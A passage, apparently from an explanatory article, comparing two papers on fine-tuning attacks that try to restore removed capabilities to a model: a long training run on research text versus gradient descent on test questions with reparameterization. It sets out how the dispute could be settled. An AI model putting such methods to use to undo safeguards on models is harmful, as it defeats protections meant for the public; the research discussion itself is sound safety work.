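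The two papers also tested different attacks. The original paper used a long training run on research text, whereas the new one used plain gradient descent on a short set of test questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the long attack on a reparameterized model. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find the version of each model that trains fastest, train both on research text for thousands of steps, and score them on independent questions whose answers can't be guessed from the options.

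O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. Their original paper makes a weaker claim than the one the reanalysis disputes, since it describes 10,000 steps as not very much in absolute terms. They also expected data to be the attacker's main difficulty, and reparameterization cannot supply data.
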